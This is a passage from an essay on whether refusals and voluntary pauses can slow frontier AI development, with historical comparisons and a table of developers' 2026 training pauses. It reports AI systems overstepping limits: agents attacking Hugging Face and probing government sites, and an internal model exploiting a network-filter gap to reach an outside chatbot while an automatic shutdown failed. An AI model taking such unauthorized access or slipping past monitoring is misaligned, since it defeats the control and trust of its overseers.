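Developers and the state government fought the bans with evictions, police and non-union workers, but the decisive opposition came from the union's own national leadership. In 1974 and 1975, with the employers' support, it took over the New South Wales branch, expelled the branch's leaders and lifted many of the bans. Much of what the union had protected still survived, including Kelly's Bush and many of the old buildings in the Rocks, near the harbor. New South Wales passed a heritage law in 1977 and, in 1979, a planning law that gave the public a larger role.

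| | Execution drugs | Shoreham | Green bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made refusal possible | Almost no revenue at stake; pressure from European governments | A role in emergency planning; support from the governor | Scarce labor; other jobs; residents' support |
| How others got round it | Pharmacies, secrecy laws, other methods | New federal rules, too late for Shoreham | Non-union labor; takeover of the union branch |
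| What lasted | A long delay in some states | The plant never opened commercially | Protected sites and new laws |

None of those who refused gave up most of their income. Nvidia would if it refused, because AI chips are its main business. Suffolk County had another advantage that AI's opponents lack, because an accident had already led regulators to give local officials a role in safety. If a serious AI accident led Congress to require, say, a state's approval of a laboratory's emergency plan, a state that refused would be in a position like Suffolk's.

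The benefits were also fairly clear to the people who refused. Suffolk's residents wanted to avoid a reactor accident near their homes, and Sydney's builders could walk in the parks they saved. Someone who refuses a frontier developer may help prevent a catastrophe but will probably never know whether they did.

### The developers' own pauses

Frontier developers themselves paused work several times in 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on how well it does.

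| Developer | What it held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Varied; many were still on hold on August 18 |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
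| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorized access to an outside chatbot | 11 days |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards | Still on hold on November 18 |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Better protection of its weights, and better alignment | At least six weeks |

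The August slowdown followed from OpenAI's own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards even during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

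In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." The measures included monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored activity.

The new measures didn't prevent another incident. On September 20, an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the activity within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI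 then paused training for the second time in three months. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as another case of needing more time.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The delay is somewhat at odds with thezvi's view, based on the share filing, that Anthropic would slow down only with others, although six weeks is much less than Amodei thinks the industry needs.

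Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original training schedule and can't tell when the delay ends. It also points out that Anthropic had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October share filing. The blogger accepts that the schedule did change, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But the company chose both dates and will decide for itself when its security is good enough.

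No supplier, investor or authority is known to have demanded any of these pauses. One might have done so privately, and staff did press for caution, but the companies say they paused for internal reasons.

Investors don't seem to have objected to Anthropic's delay either. WPXI reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that investors like caution, because Anthropic was joining a widely followed group of stock indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy its shares. Still, a supplier or investor that wanted a short pause might have less to fear from the stock market than it thinks.

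The pauses disprove the strongest form of the claim that competition prevents one company from slowing down. But they are consistent with the payoff condition, because a developer that prevents another attack or the theft of its model keeps much of the benefit, and it can end the pause when it is losing too much by waiting. Nobody has yet observed a developer accept a long delay mainly to benefit everyone else.

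### If one company shut down

Some people who fear AI argue that a frontier company should go much further and close, announcing that it doesn't know how to make its product safe. They say that closing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would send governments a signal they couldn't easily ignore, and would test other companies' claim that they would slow down if their competitors did. The usual reply is that competitors would fill the gap, and that the most careful company would no longer do safety research or influence the others.

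The direct effect of the company's closure would be small. It would delay the frontier by at most three months if the company had a three-month lead, and not at all if the company trailed. Competitors would also take over some of its computers and staff. Suppose it uses a fifth of the computing capacity available to frontier developers and the others take over all of it. Their capacity would rise by a quarter. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year, that increase would bring their next models forward by about 2.9 months, nearly cancelling the three-month delay.

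The case for closing therefore depends on how others would react. A 10 percent chance that the closure leads to a two-year joint slowdown gives an expected delay of 2.4 months, and a 30 percent chance gives about seven months. Nobody knows the real probability, but it doesn't have to be high for the possible slowdown to matter more than the lost research.

Amodei offers some evidence that companies imitate one another. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top." Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators fits the pattern, since OpenAI made the same promise and the White House accord recommended similar steps.

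thezvi accepts that the mechanism exists but thinks it comes at a high price, because Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Amodei concedes that staying ahead accelerates the field and that a company can set an example from behind, though less powerfully. thezvi adds that evaluators haven't received all the access that the companies promised. A company that copies a rival's promise may deliver less than the promise implies.

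Companies have been less likely to copy each other's training delays. A few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI published proposals for common limits on how far AI systems may surpass people, InfoCom reports. OpenAI said shared standards would spare more careful companies a competitive disadvantage. A company gives up much less by making a proposal than by halting, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor shut down.

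The effect of a closure would also depend on which company closed. Many people would dismiss the closure of a small, struggling laboratory as an excuse for failure, but that would be harder to say of Anthropic, which had just completed the largest initial public offering on record. A less drastic option would be to stop training frontier models and spend the money on safety research and persuading governments, though the company would still owe its cloud providers for computing capacity. This would answer the objection about lost research, but competitors could still continue.

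### Whether refusals for other reasons help

Delaying a data center by a year holds back computing equally whether the cause is a dispute about water or concern about AI risk. Someone who wants more time for safety research may therefore welcome a refusal whatever its motive. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He believes a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the problems, but that current models are far more informative.

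A delay helps safety only if developers spend the time on it. In a planned pause, a company can move researchers and computers to safety work, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they did. When computing capacity arrives late, the company has fewer computers for everything. OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers, so it is tempting to cut in a shortage.

Refusals for other reasons can also move a danger elsewhere. When drug companies stopped supplying prisons with execution drugs, some states adopted worse methods. Long Island replaced the power that the Shoreham nuclear plant would have supplied mostly by burning oil and gas, which also harms people. A developer that can't build in Texas may move to a country with less oversight, and its safety practices will probably stay the same.

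Relying on complaints about water and electricity to oppose AI is also politically risky, because a developer can install better cooling, pay for its own power plant and claim to have met every objection. Legislators may then think they have dealt with AI. If activists who mainly fear extinction exaggerate AI's water use, people who discover this may stop believing them about extinction. Suspicion that AI companies want safety rules to keep out competitors has already damaged their request for an antitrust exemption.

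The green bans are the best evidence to the contrary. Their supporters included people who wanted parks, cheap housing, the preservation of old buildings or work they could be proud of, and together they helped produce laws that outlasted the union branch. The fight over data centers could similarly leave states with audits, disclosure rules and officials who know how to stop a project. Texas has already made developers answer questions about water and power, and its legislature could also make them say what they intend to train.
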